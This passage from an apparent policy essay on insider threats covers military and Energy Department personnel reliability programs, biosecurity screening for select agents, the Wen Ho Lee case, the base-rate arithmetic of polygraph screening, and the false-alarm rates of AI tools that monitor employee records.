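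Counting deaths gives the opposite result. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers or members of the public. That count excludes a Chicago researcher who died in 2009 after working with a weakened strain of plague that was exempt from the rules. The anthrax letters killed five people in a few weeks, and whoever sent them chose victims who had no warning. A careless worker usually endangers people in the same room, who know what they were exposed to and can start treatment that day.

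In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, reportedly because workers failed to replace a filter, and at least 66 people died.

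## How personnel reliability programs work

Governments use personnel reliability programs to try to limit both carelessness and malice among people who work with dangerous material. These programs certify people for the work, keep monitoring them and remove those judged unfit. The US military runs the best-known one, for people who handle nuclear weapons, and other agencies have borrowed from it.

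### One sergeant's certification

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in May 2022) classifies positions by access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them. An Air Force sergeant who maintains nuclear missiles holds a "critical" position because he has access to the missiles and enough technical knowledge to damage them. A crane operator who moves weapons has the access without the knowledge and holds a "controlled" position. Cooks and clerks in the same unit have neither and need no certification.

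Luis first needs a background investigation. A critical position requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. A controlled position requires only Secret eligibility. If the unit needs Luis sooner, it can give him interim certification based on an older or lower clearance, and the guards' entry list then marks his certification as interim.

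A medical officer reads the candidate's health records. If the records are inadequate, the officer evaluates the candidate and may bring in a mental health specialist. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), a Stanford study of the program, listed reforms that the military had not adopted, including a physician's examination for every candidate and standardized psychological tests. The current manual does not require either of these.

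The certifying official, usually Luis's commander, then reviews Luis's personnel file and anything else known about him locally, and interviews him in person. In the interview, Luis learns he must report anything about himself or his colleagues that could affect their reliability.

The commander makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". Debt, unexplained wealth, heavy drinking, dishonesty and past security violations all count against Luis, but the commander can excuse most of them if they are old, isolated or resolved. A few things disqualify him automatically, including drug dealing, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the commander's loss of confidence in him. That last ground gives the commander a good deal of discretion even over automatic disqualification.

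After Luis is certified, he is monitored for as long as he holds the job. The commander must observe him often, supervisors and peers must pass on their concerns, and medical staff must notify the commander if an illness or a prescription might impair him. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires all certified service members to take a drug test every calendar year.

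Suppose Luis's marriage breaks up and he starts taking pills to sleep. He is supposed to report it. The commander can suspend him from nuclear duties for up to three months, extend the suspension in steps to a year, and send him back once the trouble has passed. If the commander decides instead that Luis no longer meets the standard, Luis gets the reasons in writing within 15 working days and a more senior official reviews the case. If that official agrees, Luis is decertified, and the decision stays on his permanent record. He can apply for reinstatement if the cause has gone away. After an alcohol disorder, for example, reinstatement requires intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

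All this depends on candor, and Luis has a reason to keep quiet. He may lose his job for months if he mentions the pills, and probably won't if he doesn't. The rules do allow some confidentiality. A certified person who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially, and the medical officer can then recommend a suspension without telling the commander why. But even with similar confidentiality, Luis would be off the job, and his colleagues would notice.

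### The two-person rule

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with the protected material or system. It is the only part of the program that doesn't require anyone to judge an employee's character. Whatever the employee intends, a colleague is present who should know enough about the work to recognize a wrong step.

If one certified worker in 1,000 would sabotage a missile given the chance, and the Air Force paired workers at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two saboteurs. Screening still matters, because the two-person rule works only if the second person is reliable. That is presumably why the manual forbids pairing two people with interim certification.

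But people who work together become friends, share grievances and cover for each other. Camp and Williams describe how a production director, a finance official, engineers and technicians took part in a theft of isotopes at Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian plant. Other workers excused it, saying there was no other way to make money. Dumas (2001) argues more generally that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence. He lists boredom, isolation and routine among the conditions that make people unreliable, so a second person who has stopped paying attention adds little protection.

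The rule also doesn't stop people from disclosing what they remember. Klaus Fuchs learned much of the information he leaked in meetings with many colleagues present.

A two-person rule would have helped in simpler cases, such as Leonid Smirnov's uranium theft. Glenn Michael Souther, a Navy reservist who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, worked odd hours, when he was unlikely to be noticed, at an intelligence center that kept no record of who came and went. Camp and Williams think the rule could have helped there too. Relying on colleagues to report him failed because nobody he served with in nearly a decade reported his unexplained money or suspicious foreign travel.

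Biologists have mostly resisted the two-person rule. *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*, Imperiale's slides on a 2009 meeting about select agent laboratories, lists a "general lack of support" for the rule among the themes. Their reluctance is understandable, because a second person in a containment room doubles the labor and is one more person who could get infected, and even an attentive colleague might not see someone pocket a trace of bacteria. But working side by side provides witnesses, which helped the FBI clear the staff of the Midwestern company in the anthrax case.

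### How many people the military removes

Abrams collected the Defense Department's annual totals for 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the military had 119,625 certified people and decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. By 1990 it had 66,510 and decertified 1,900, or 2.9 percent. Over the whole period there were about 66,000 decertifications in 1.6 million person-years, an average of 4 percent a year.

| Reason for removal | Removals, 1975–1990 |
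|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

The program mostly removed people for taking drugs, drinking, breaking the law or doing the job badly. None of these categories is espionage, theft or sabotage, although a court-martial could be for any of those three.

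The 1990 figure counts the 1,900 people the military found and removed over a whole year, and many of them had nothing worse than a poor attitude. Abrams was therefore wrong to infer from it that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number of unstable people nobody noticed could have been much larger or much smaller.

The certified population has since shrunk a great deal. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counts 10,603 people in the program at the end of 2016. That year, the Air Force had moved another 36,464 security personnel to a separate standard for everyone who carries a weapon on duty. That standard covers the same nine essentials, including a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview and continuous monitoring.

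When the Air Force made this change, it reexamined 3,167 security personnel who had earlier been removed from the reliability program or refused entry to it. It found that 2,628 of them (83 percent) could now qualify. Some had recovered from medical problems. Others had been excluded under conditions that the program had since dropped, including poor job performance after hypnosis. The result suggests that most of these exclusions reflected temporary problems or overly strict rules. But the Air Force was short of qualified guards at the time, which also gave it a reason to be lenient.

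Commanders have also applied the standards unevenly. Until October 2015, commanders did the first review of anyone leaving their unit for a nuclear job, and these commanders often had no nuclear experience. Air Force officials told GAO that the reviews were often too strict or too lax. A central office staffed by specialists now handles many of them.

### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy runs a parallel system called the Human Reliability Program. Its members need a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets, but the clearance alone is not enough. The department's *Human Reliability Program* (2017), a proposed revision of the rules, explains that officials deciding on a clearance may not consider what the person's job requires. They can therefore clear someone who is trustworthy with documents but whose health makes it unsafe for them to drive a truck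 carrying a warhead.

The department recertifies everyone in the program each year. Recertification includes a supervisor's review, a security review and a medical assessment with a psychological evaluation. Members also face random drug and alcohol tests. On paper, these requirements are stricter than those of the military program, where Luis could go for years without speaking to a psychologist.

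The Human Reliability Program has also had administrative problems. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2015) responded to allegations of "sabotage and mishandling" of the program in the office that transports nuclear weapons. Tabirian (2016), in *DOE IG Identifies Delays in Human Reliability Program Adjudication Process*, reported the inspector general's finding that transport agents whom the office had temporarily removed were given no time frame for a decision. An agent considering admitting a drinking problem might well keep quiet if the wait could last indefinitely.

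### What a biologist has to pass

Dana, the laboratory technician, faces a much lighter check than Luis. The main requirement for anyone who works with select agents is the FBI's security risk assessment, described in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Dana supplies her fingerprints and answers questions about any criminal record, illegal drug use, mental health history and dishonorable discharge from the military. The FBI then searches federal databases.

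The law bars anyone who has been convicted of, or is under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and anyone who is a fugitive, uses illegal drugs or is in the country unlawfully. It also bars anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, most citizens of countries that sponsor terrorism, and people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. If police later arrest an approved person, the FBI is automatically notified. By 2009 the bureau had also begun rechecking approved people's names about every six months.

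This is mainly a records search. Nobody has to interview Dana, read her medical files, check her debts or call her last supervisor. Years of voluntary psychiatric treatment like Ivins's would not have disqualified her.

Very few people fail. The board learned that fewer than 1 percent of applicants fell into a barred category. The military's rate of 4 percent a year is higher partly because its standards are broader than the FBI's, which don't bar anyone for a poor attitude.

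If Dana's laboratory has Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, she has to satisfy her employer as well. Government rules issued in 2012 and still in force require these laboratories to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterward. The laboratories must also give staff a way to report their own or their colleagues' problems, and train them to use it. The rules leave most of the details to each institution, so a university might rely on references and a conversation while a federal laboratory would require a full background investigation.

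The Army requires more. Its Biological Personnel Reliability Program follows the nuclear model. Staff undergo medical and personnel screening before certification, and supervisors and peers monitor them afterward. Yet Ivins, the Army's most notorious suspect, kept his access to anthrax for four years after the Army tightened its controls.

### Why the board rejected a national program

After Ivins's death, the government asked the biosecurity board whether to extend a program like the Army's to every select agent laboratory in the country. In May 2009 the board advised against it, at least for the time being.

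The board's main reason was that it found little evidence that any of the usual tools could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought using them to identify someone with malicious intent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. It considered credit checks "essentially meaningless" in a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to tenured professors. It saw medical examinations as useful for safety but found no evidence that they protect against insiders.

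The board also thought a system built around weapons was a poor fit for biology. Most select agents occur in nature, so securing laboratory stocks protects only some of the supply. Because living organisms multiply, a thief needs only a tiny sample, and laboratories can't inventory them the way warheads are inventoried. Nearly all the research is unclassified, and universities do much of it. The board feared that intrusive vetting would push good scientists into other fields or countries, leaving the United States worse prepared for outbreaks and attacks. It also suggested that cutting these researchers off from their peers might make insider attacks more likely.

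So it recommended improving the FBI check, dividing or shortening the list of agents, and encouraging attentive leadership, which many of the people it consulted considered the best defense. Individual institutions could still set up reliability programs.

But the board acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on the personnel reliability side of the anthrax investigation, so it dismissed the need for a national program without studying the case that mattered most. Its point about nature also doesn't apply well to that case, since the Ames strain is almost unknown outside laboratories.

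The low failure rate was also weaker evidence than the board thought. The board took it as a sign that institutions were screening out unsuitable people before they applied, but the rate would be just as low if the FBI's criteria were too narrow to catch most unsuitable people. The board also wanted proof that reliability measures work, but its own warning that scientists would leave was only a prediction.

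Another advisory group put more emphasis on what happens after hiring. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening, so it discusses how to monitor employees as well as how to select them. Smithson (2009), in *Remarks of Amy E. Smithson, PhD*, told the board's public meeting that scientists are comfortable with deadly pathogens because they know the safeguards, whereas the mere mention of anthrax or plague frightens many policymakers and members of the public. The public has a legitimate say in this because it would bear the consequences of a mistake.

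The board was right about psychological tests and credit checks, given the evidence it had, but its case for leaving further monitoring to each laboratory's discretion was weaker. The 2012 rules divided the list, as the board had wanted, but made monitoring compulsory for the top tier.

### Failures among certified people

The worst cluster of failures Abrams describes involved four men from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, all of whom the military had certified. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower after weeks of strange behavior, including talk of suicide. In July a technician on a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple. In August police arrested a reserve officer who had once held a command at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death. The following January another submarine technician, Shyam Drizpaul, killed two shipmates, a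 pawnshop clerk, and then himself.

Reviews of the men's records had found nothing that should have cost them their certification. But the Navy later learned that people had known Drizpaul to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin. None of this had reached his superiors. The Marine would also have lost his certification if anyone had reported what he was saying. None of the four misused a nuclear weapon, so the program didn't fail at its central purpose, but it did miss men in serious trouble.

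Later failures were less violent but involved more people. Chatham House, a British research institute, mentions several cases of misconduct among American nuclear personnel in 2013, including an officer caught asleep with a door open against the rules. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating by chance while investigating drug possession. The Air Force took about 90 officers off duty, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Some had shared or received answers, and others had known about the cheating and said nothing.

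The officers cheated to protect their careers. The test was meant to show who was competent, but commanders treated near-perfect scores as a condition of promotion. For a reliability program, the failure to report the cheating was worse than the cheating itself. Peer reporting depends on rule-breakers being a minority whom their colleagues disapprove of, and it stops working once the misconduct is normal.

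In a similar case, investigators in 2016 found a drug ring among airmen who guarded missiles at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, because one of them made a mistake on social media. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 of the airmen and that courts-martial had convicted six of using or distributing LSD. A single use should have permanently disqualified an airman, because LSD can cause flashbacks. Nobody accused the airmen of taking drugs on duty.

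After the scandals of 2013 and 2014, the Defense Department ordered two reviews of its nuclear forces. According to GAO, the reviewers concluded that the reliability programs had become too complicated, and that constant inspections had led units to focus on passing them rather than on whether their people were reliable. In response, the department simplified the rules and told inspectors to spend less time on paperwork.

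### Evidence that the programs work

Removal counts measure how active a program is, not how many attacks it prevents. The military removed 1,900 people in 1990, and that count would be the same whether or not any of them would ever have done harm. Testing whether screening prevents attacks would require comparing screened workers with similar unscreened ones, and no government will give unscreened people access to nuclear weapons for such a test.

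Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon or set one off without authority. Personnel reliability programs may be the reason, but it may also be that hardly anyone wants to do such a thing, or that locks, codes, guards and the two-person rule stop the few who do. These explanations are hard to separate because the military uses all these measures together.

The evidence is better for drug testing. Abrams reports that 27 percent of military respondents to a 1980 survey had used drugs in the previous month. By the late 1980s, only 9 percent said they had used any in the previous year. Earlier surveys had found similar rates of drug use among civilians and service members, but later ones found lower rates in the military. Abrams attributes the drop to widespread urine testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. Removals from the nuclear program also fell, from 4.9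 percent in 1983 to 3.6 percent a year later. This success with drugs doesn't show that the rest of the program can detect disloyalty or rage, because a drug test checks for something specific, gives a fairly objective result and carries a known penalty, none of which is true of a commander's judgment of a service member's integrity.

Efforts to stop insider threats do occasionally appear to succeed. Schouten thinks a separate federal insider threat program, which President Obama ordered in 2011, probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass violence. According to prosecutors, Hasson had used his work computers in the planning. If Schouten is right, monitoring employees' behavior stopped a man who had already passed whatever screening the Coast Guard required.

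The agencies have been slow to evaluate these programs. In 2017, more than a year after the Air Force moved its guards to the new standard, officials told GAO they had not yet reviewed how well it was working.

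## Missed warnings and false alarms

Reliability programs depend on someone noticing a worrying sign in a colleague and acting on it. An organization can fail by ignoring a sign in someone who then does harm, or by acting on a sign in someone who never would have. Becoming more alert usually leads to fewer missed warnings but more false alarms.

### Why organizations miss the signs

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons about missed warnings from cases involving nuclear sites, banks, bodyguards, intelligence agencies and armies. The lessons point to a few causes.

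One reason organizations miss warnings is the belief that it can't happen here. In 1984, after an Indian army operation against Sikh separatists, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi received death threats. Her security staff added guards to keep attackers out, and some officials wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because moving them would have made her claim to be secular look false. Two Sikh guards killed her that October. The same belief leads experts to discount conspiracies among insiders. In a survey of nuclear security specialists, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, though groups committed about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. The belief also discourages planning for failure. The accident plan for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant reportedly described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable".

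Another cause is too much trust in background checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed lie detector tests. Other people change after they are hired. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), one of Indira Gandhi's killers had been a loyal guard until weeks before the assassination. Background checks also can't predict coercion. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. Checks for loyalty also miss people who are loyal but careless, such as John Deutch, a CIA director who handled highly sensitive secrets on a computer connected to the internet.

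Colleagues often have good reasons not to report what they see. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. But removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army needed psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base. All his formal evaluations were positive. When counterterrorism investigators found his emails to an extremist cleric, they checked those evaluations and took no further action.

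Incentives can also undermine security rules. At Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium, the guard company Wackenhut told its guards in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the company collected bonuses.

Some organizations rely too heavily on a single barrier. The makers of one radiation detector were confident it would catch a particular sample, but when a security expert from Livermore tested it, it missed the sample three times out of five. Insiders may also know the barriers well. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, could look up whether the bureau was investigating him.

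The last cause is neglect of morale and security culture. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. They recommend cheap remedies, including complaint procedures that lead to action and restraints on bosses who bully their staff.

Bunn and Sagan's most striking example of poor culture involves outsiders. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through the fences at Y-12 and hammered on the wall of the uranium building. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of checking. Bunn and Sagan reasonably blame the site's culture, but the false alarms also caused the guards to miss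 the warning.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Bunn and Sagan describe their guide as a collection of serious mistakes. Such a collection can show that warning signs came before an attack, but not how often the same signs appear when no attack follows.

The computer sabotage study also found that 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom will sabotage its computers. Nearly all five will have worried someone. But if one in ten of the harmless employees has too, that is about 1,000 more people, and only about one in 200 of the employees who have worried someone is a saboteur. The usefulness of this warning sign depends on how many harmless employees also worry someone, which the study does not report.

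Hindsight can make warning signs look more telling than they were, as it may have with Ivins's old forms, because people rarely search the files of those who did no harm.

Sharif Mobley is a borderline case of a missed warning. He worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels", and told some union colleagues to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported his remarks. In 2010 Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. His coworkers should have reported the remarks, but Bunn and Sagan describe no harm to any of the plants, so it's unclear what a report would have prevented.

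A warning sign is informative to the extent that it is more common among dangerous people than among harmless ones. Demotions and disputes happen to many employees, so the 92 percent figure is little help in judging any one of them. Defending suicide bombers while corresponding with a known terrorist, as Hasan did, is much rarer. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studied the Fort Hood shooting, argues that stopping him was feasible, and the problem of case selection barely weakens her argument. Gandhi's decision is harder to condemn. The proposed precaution looks obviously right only because two of her Sikh guards killed her, and it would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion.

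Even an organization that read every warning sign correctly would miss some people. The 2018 version of the guide mentions a German analysis of people who went to fight in Syria, which found that 13 percent had shown no warning signs before they arrived there.

Banerjee (2019), in *Book Review of "Insider Threats" by Matthew Bunn and Scott D. Sagan*, notes that the book, which grew out of this work, pays less attention to organizations that become paranoid and see threats everywhere. Bunn and Sagan could reply that they were writing against complacency. Much of their advice also doesn't depend on guessing who is dangerous. Fixing the cameras at Y-12 or handling complaints fairly would be worthwhile no matter how rare saboteurs are.

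### Wen Ho Lee

The government made both errors in its treatment of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In 1995, an expert panel convened by the Department of Energy concluded that China had obtained some classified information about American nuclear weapons. The department then looked for the source of a suspected leak about the W-88 warhead.

*The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of a later Justice Department review, found that this search should have produced several suspects but instead became "a funnel" from which only Lee and his wife, Sylvia, emerged. The Energy Department also overstated what the experts had concluded. The FBI accepted the department's account and ignored other people and sites that could have been the source.

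Lee was breaking the rules, though not in the way investigators suspected. According to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), he copied nuclear weapons data equivalent to more than 400,000 pages onto an unclassified computer system and then onto portable tapes. He made the tapes between 1993 and 1997, and the FBI was investigating him for part of that time. The FBI could have searched his computer files but didn't.

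The FBI also wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets, so that he wouldn't realize he was a suspect. In August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that the investigation was no reason to leave that access in place. The department did not act until December 1998. The Attorney General's Review Team, which carried out the Justice Department review, faulted both agencies for never working out how to limit Lee's access without alerting him. For most of the investigation, he could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents.

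That December, examiners from Wackenhut gave Lee a lie detector test and reported that he had passed. The FBI nearly closed the case, but its specialists later rejected the result. Lee told investigators that the tapes, which have never been found, were still in his office on the day of the test.

The government then went to the other extreme. Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. A senior weapons official testified that the data could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. The government held Lee in solitary confinement and allowed him to see his family for one hour a week.

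On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, and he went free that day. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Parker told Lee that the court had been "led astray" by the government's arguments for detaining him, and apologized for the unfair way the government had held him. But Parker said that Lee had committed a serious crime and that 278 days was not an unjust sentence.

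FBI Director Louis Freeh and Attorney General Janet Reno defended their handling of the case. Freeh said in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* that the plea agreement gave investigators a way to learn what had happened to the data. Reno told reporters, "I am not embarrassed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*. Lee had sued the government for leaking private information about him. Physics Today's *Media pay damages to Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee* (2006) reports that he settled for $1.65 million, of which five news organizations paid $750,000.

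Nobody has shown that Lee gave the data to anyone, so on the proven facts he was a reckless insider rather than a spy. The Senate subcommittee thought he had lied too often for his own account to settle the matter. The subcommittee and the Justice Department's reviewers both rejected claims that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity. But no court ruled on Lee's claim of selective prosecution, because the plea agreement ended the case. The government had not yet produced all the documents Parker had ordered, some of which concerned that claim.

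Restricting Lee's access in 1996 would have done him little harm if he was innocent, and it might have prevented the 1997 copying. The government did not take this mild measure for more than two years, and then it took one of the harshest available.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The suspicions about China also led the Energy Department to start screening employees with polygraphs, which record physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* says the program began in March 1999 with about 800 people. That fall Congress ordered the department to expand it to 13,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson maintained that 800 was enough.

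The department also paid for a scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its central example is a hypothetical test given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A randomly chosen spy would therefore look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. The reviewers considered this better than real polygraphs could be expected to achieve.

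Whoever runs the test has to choose how suspicious a result must look before it counts as a failure. The example compares a sensitive setting, meant to catch most of the spies, with one that requires stronger signs of deception.

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Total flagged | 1,606 | 41 |
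| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to find eight spies among 1,606 people, nearly a sixth of the workforce. The stricter setting would produce a manageable list, though about 19 of every 20 people on it would be loyal. Most of the spies would keep their jobs and have a passed test in their favor.

The last row of the table comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence:

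**share of flagged people who are guilty = (b × s) ÷ [(b × s) + (1 − b) × f]**

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of guilty people the test flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. At the sensitive setting, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16. The numerator is 0.0008 and the denominator is about 0.1606, which gives about 0.005, or one in 200.

The proportion of tested people who are guilty matters most. If the same test were used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83 percent of those flagged at the sensitive setting would be guilty. A detective could therefore correctly report that most people the machine flags are guilty, even if a laboratory security officer finds that most are innocent.

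The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites research that it says shows accuracy of 80 to 98 percent, mostly in tests about specific events. Suppose a screening test correctly classified 98 percent of spies and 98 percent of loyal employees. In a workforce of about 10,000 that included 10 spies, it would catch nearly all the spies but also flag about 200 loyal employees, so more than 95 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

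A better argument for the polygraph is that it may deter spies and prompt confessions. The National Research Council thought this likely, though it found little research on deterrence. It also warned about harm from false positives. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were sidelined for years. Polygraphs can also create a false sense of security. Officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing the test cleared a person of suspicion, and Lee's Wackenhut result had much the same effect on the FBI.

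In 2006 the Energy Department stopped using the polygraph for general screening without a specific cause, though it kept random evaluations that could include a test. The change cut the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to at most 2,500.

### Combined evidence and milder responses

The example assumes a single test, but a real security office also has supervisors' reports, financial records and computer logs. Suppose investigators give the 1,606 flagged people a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. About six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. A third such test would leave about five spies and 41 loyal employees. The single test's stricter setting flags almost the same number of loyal employees but catches only two spies, so combining evidence can be much better than making one test stricter.

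Independent warning signs are hard to find. An employee going through a divorce may start drinking, run into debt and come in late. A security officer might count three warning signs, but because they share a cause, together they may be little more evidence of a threat than the divorce alone. The National Research Council found no serious studies of combining the polygraph with other screening methods, and no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as a second stage.

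Milder responses also help, by making mistakes less harmful. At the sensitive setting, the test flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy. Acting on a failed test is worthwhile only if stopping a spy prevents more than 200 times the harm that the same action does to a loyal employee. Firing everyone who failed would wreck many careers and might cripple the laboratory. Having them work with a colleague for a month would be far less harmful, and could easily be justified where one person could steal plague bacteria.

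The response also has to suit the danger. Requiring someone to work with a colleague does little to prevent them from disclosing secrets, as Fuchs showed, so limiting Lee's access to new secrets would have been more useful.

Temporary measures can also do harm. The CIA officers were supposedly just waiting for an answer, but a suspension that lasts for years is hard to distinguish from a punishment. Suspensions also discourage the candor that reliability programs depend on. Support is the safest response to a weak warning sign, because help with drinking or debt also benefits people who were never going to harm anyone.

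Precautions such as the two-person rule apply to everyone, so they do not single anyone out. The National Research Council also favored security measures that reduce reliance on screening employees.

The reply is largely right. The arithmetic is a strong argument against firing or jailing people over a weak warning sign, but it doesn't justify ignoring the sign.

### AI-assisted detection

Employers increasingly use AI to look for insider threats in computer logs and other records. MeriTalk reports that the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is using AI to spot risks earlier while keeping people involved in the decisions. INSA, an association for the intelligence and national security community, argues that simple tools such as keyword alerts can raise false alarms and miss context. A system that can infer what an employee was trying to do could plausibly improve on these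 tools.

*Insight-LLM* (2025) describes a system that found 96.8 percent of the threats in a widely used set of simulated employee records, with a false positive rate of 4.8 percent. If those rates held for the workforce of 10,000, the system would catch nearly all 10 spies and flag about 480 innocent people. About one flagged person in 50 would be a spy, compared with one in 200 in the polygraph example.

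That is a real improvement, but it assumes the error rate applies once to each person. If it applied to each day's activity, and the errors fell at random, nearly everyone would be flagged within a few months. The paper also reports that about 96 percent of the system's alarms were correct. By the formula above, this is possible only if at least half of the test cases were threats, which makes the test more like screening the criminal suspects than screening the laboratory staff.

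*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a more realistic mixture of 381 ordinary log entries and four planted threats. Both language models it tested found all four threats, but one had a false alarm rate slightly above 10 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a program detects threats in this mixture, because a program that never raised an alarm would have classified about 99 percent of the entries correctly.

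*OrgForge-IT* (2026) found an even larger gap between two models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, that had identical scores on a standard measure combining threat detection with avoiding wrong accusations. On ordinary behavior, DeepSeek's false positive rate was 2.1 percent and Llama's was 81.3 percent. DeepSeek escalated three people for investigation, while Llama escalated 41. Another model kept its false alarms fairly low partly by giving no verdict on ambiguous signs, and missed some real threats as a result.

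Newer models have since overtaken both and may do much better. But in a workforce with one spy per 1,000 people, a system that catches 80 percent of the spies needs a false positive rate of about 0.08 percent for half of the people it flags to be spies. DeepSeek's false positive rate was about 26 times that.

AI could help more by reducing the work of following up on alarms. If a model could read the records of 475 flagged employees and find innocent explanations for most of the alarms, human investigators could concentrate on the few left. This would work only if the second review used different evidence, since a model that rereads the same logs may repeat the same mistakes. It would also mean closely examining the records of hundreds of innocent people, who might never know.

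There are too few real cases to show how well any of this works. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report on nuclear facilities, lists the shortage of data among the main difficulties and warns that AI monitoring creates risks to privacy, fairness and security. Simulated insiders behave as their designers imagine insiders would, so a system that catches every simulated insider could still miss a real one.

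## How often insiders cause serious harm

Turning the insider cases into base rates takes one division:

**rate = events ÷ person-years of access**

People can reasonably disagree about both numbers in the division. The anthrax letters are five events if counted by deaths, two by mailings, and one by attackers. Attackers are the right unit for judging how dangerous insiders are, because all the deaths followed from one person's decision to kill. So an event here means an insider deliberately using a pathogen to kill at least one person. The calculation also depends on an insider having sent the letters, which is likely but unproven.

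### How many people have had access

The exposed population is everyone approved to work with select agents in the United States. GAO reported in 2009 that 8,335 people had active approval at the end of 2004, 9,603 in 2005, 10,134 in 2006, 10,473 in 2007 and 10,365 in 2008. It found no counts for earlier years. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 9,916 people in 2017, 8,367 in 2021 and 8,599 in 2023. The figure for 2024 is 8,902.

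Adding these counts and filling in the missing years by linear interpolation gives about 202,000 person-years from 2004 through 2024. Extending the estimate to cover 2001 through 2026 takes some guesswork. If 8,000 people a year had access from 2001 through 2003, and the 2024 figure held through 2025 and 2026, the total is about 244,000.

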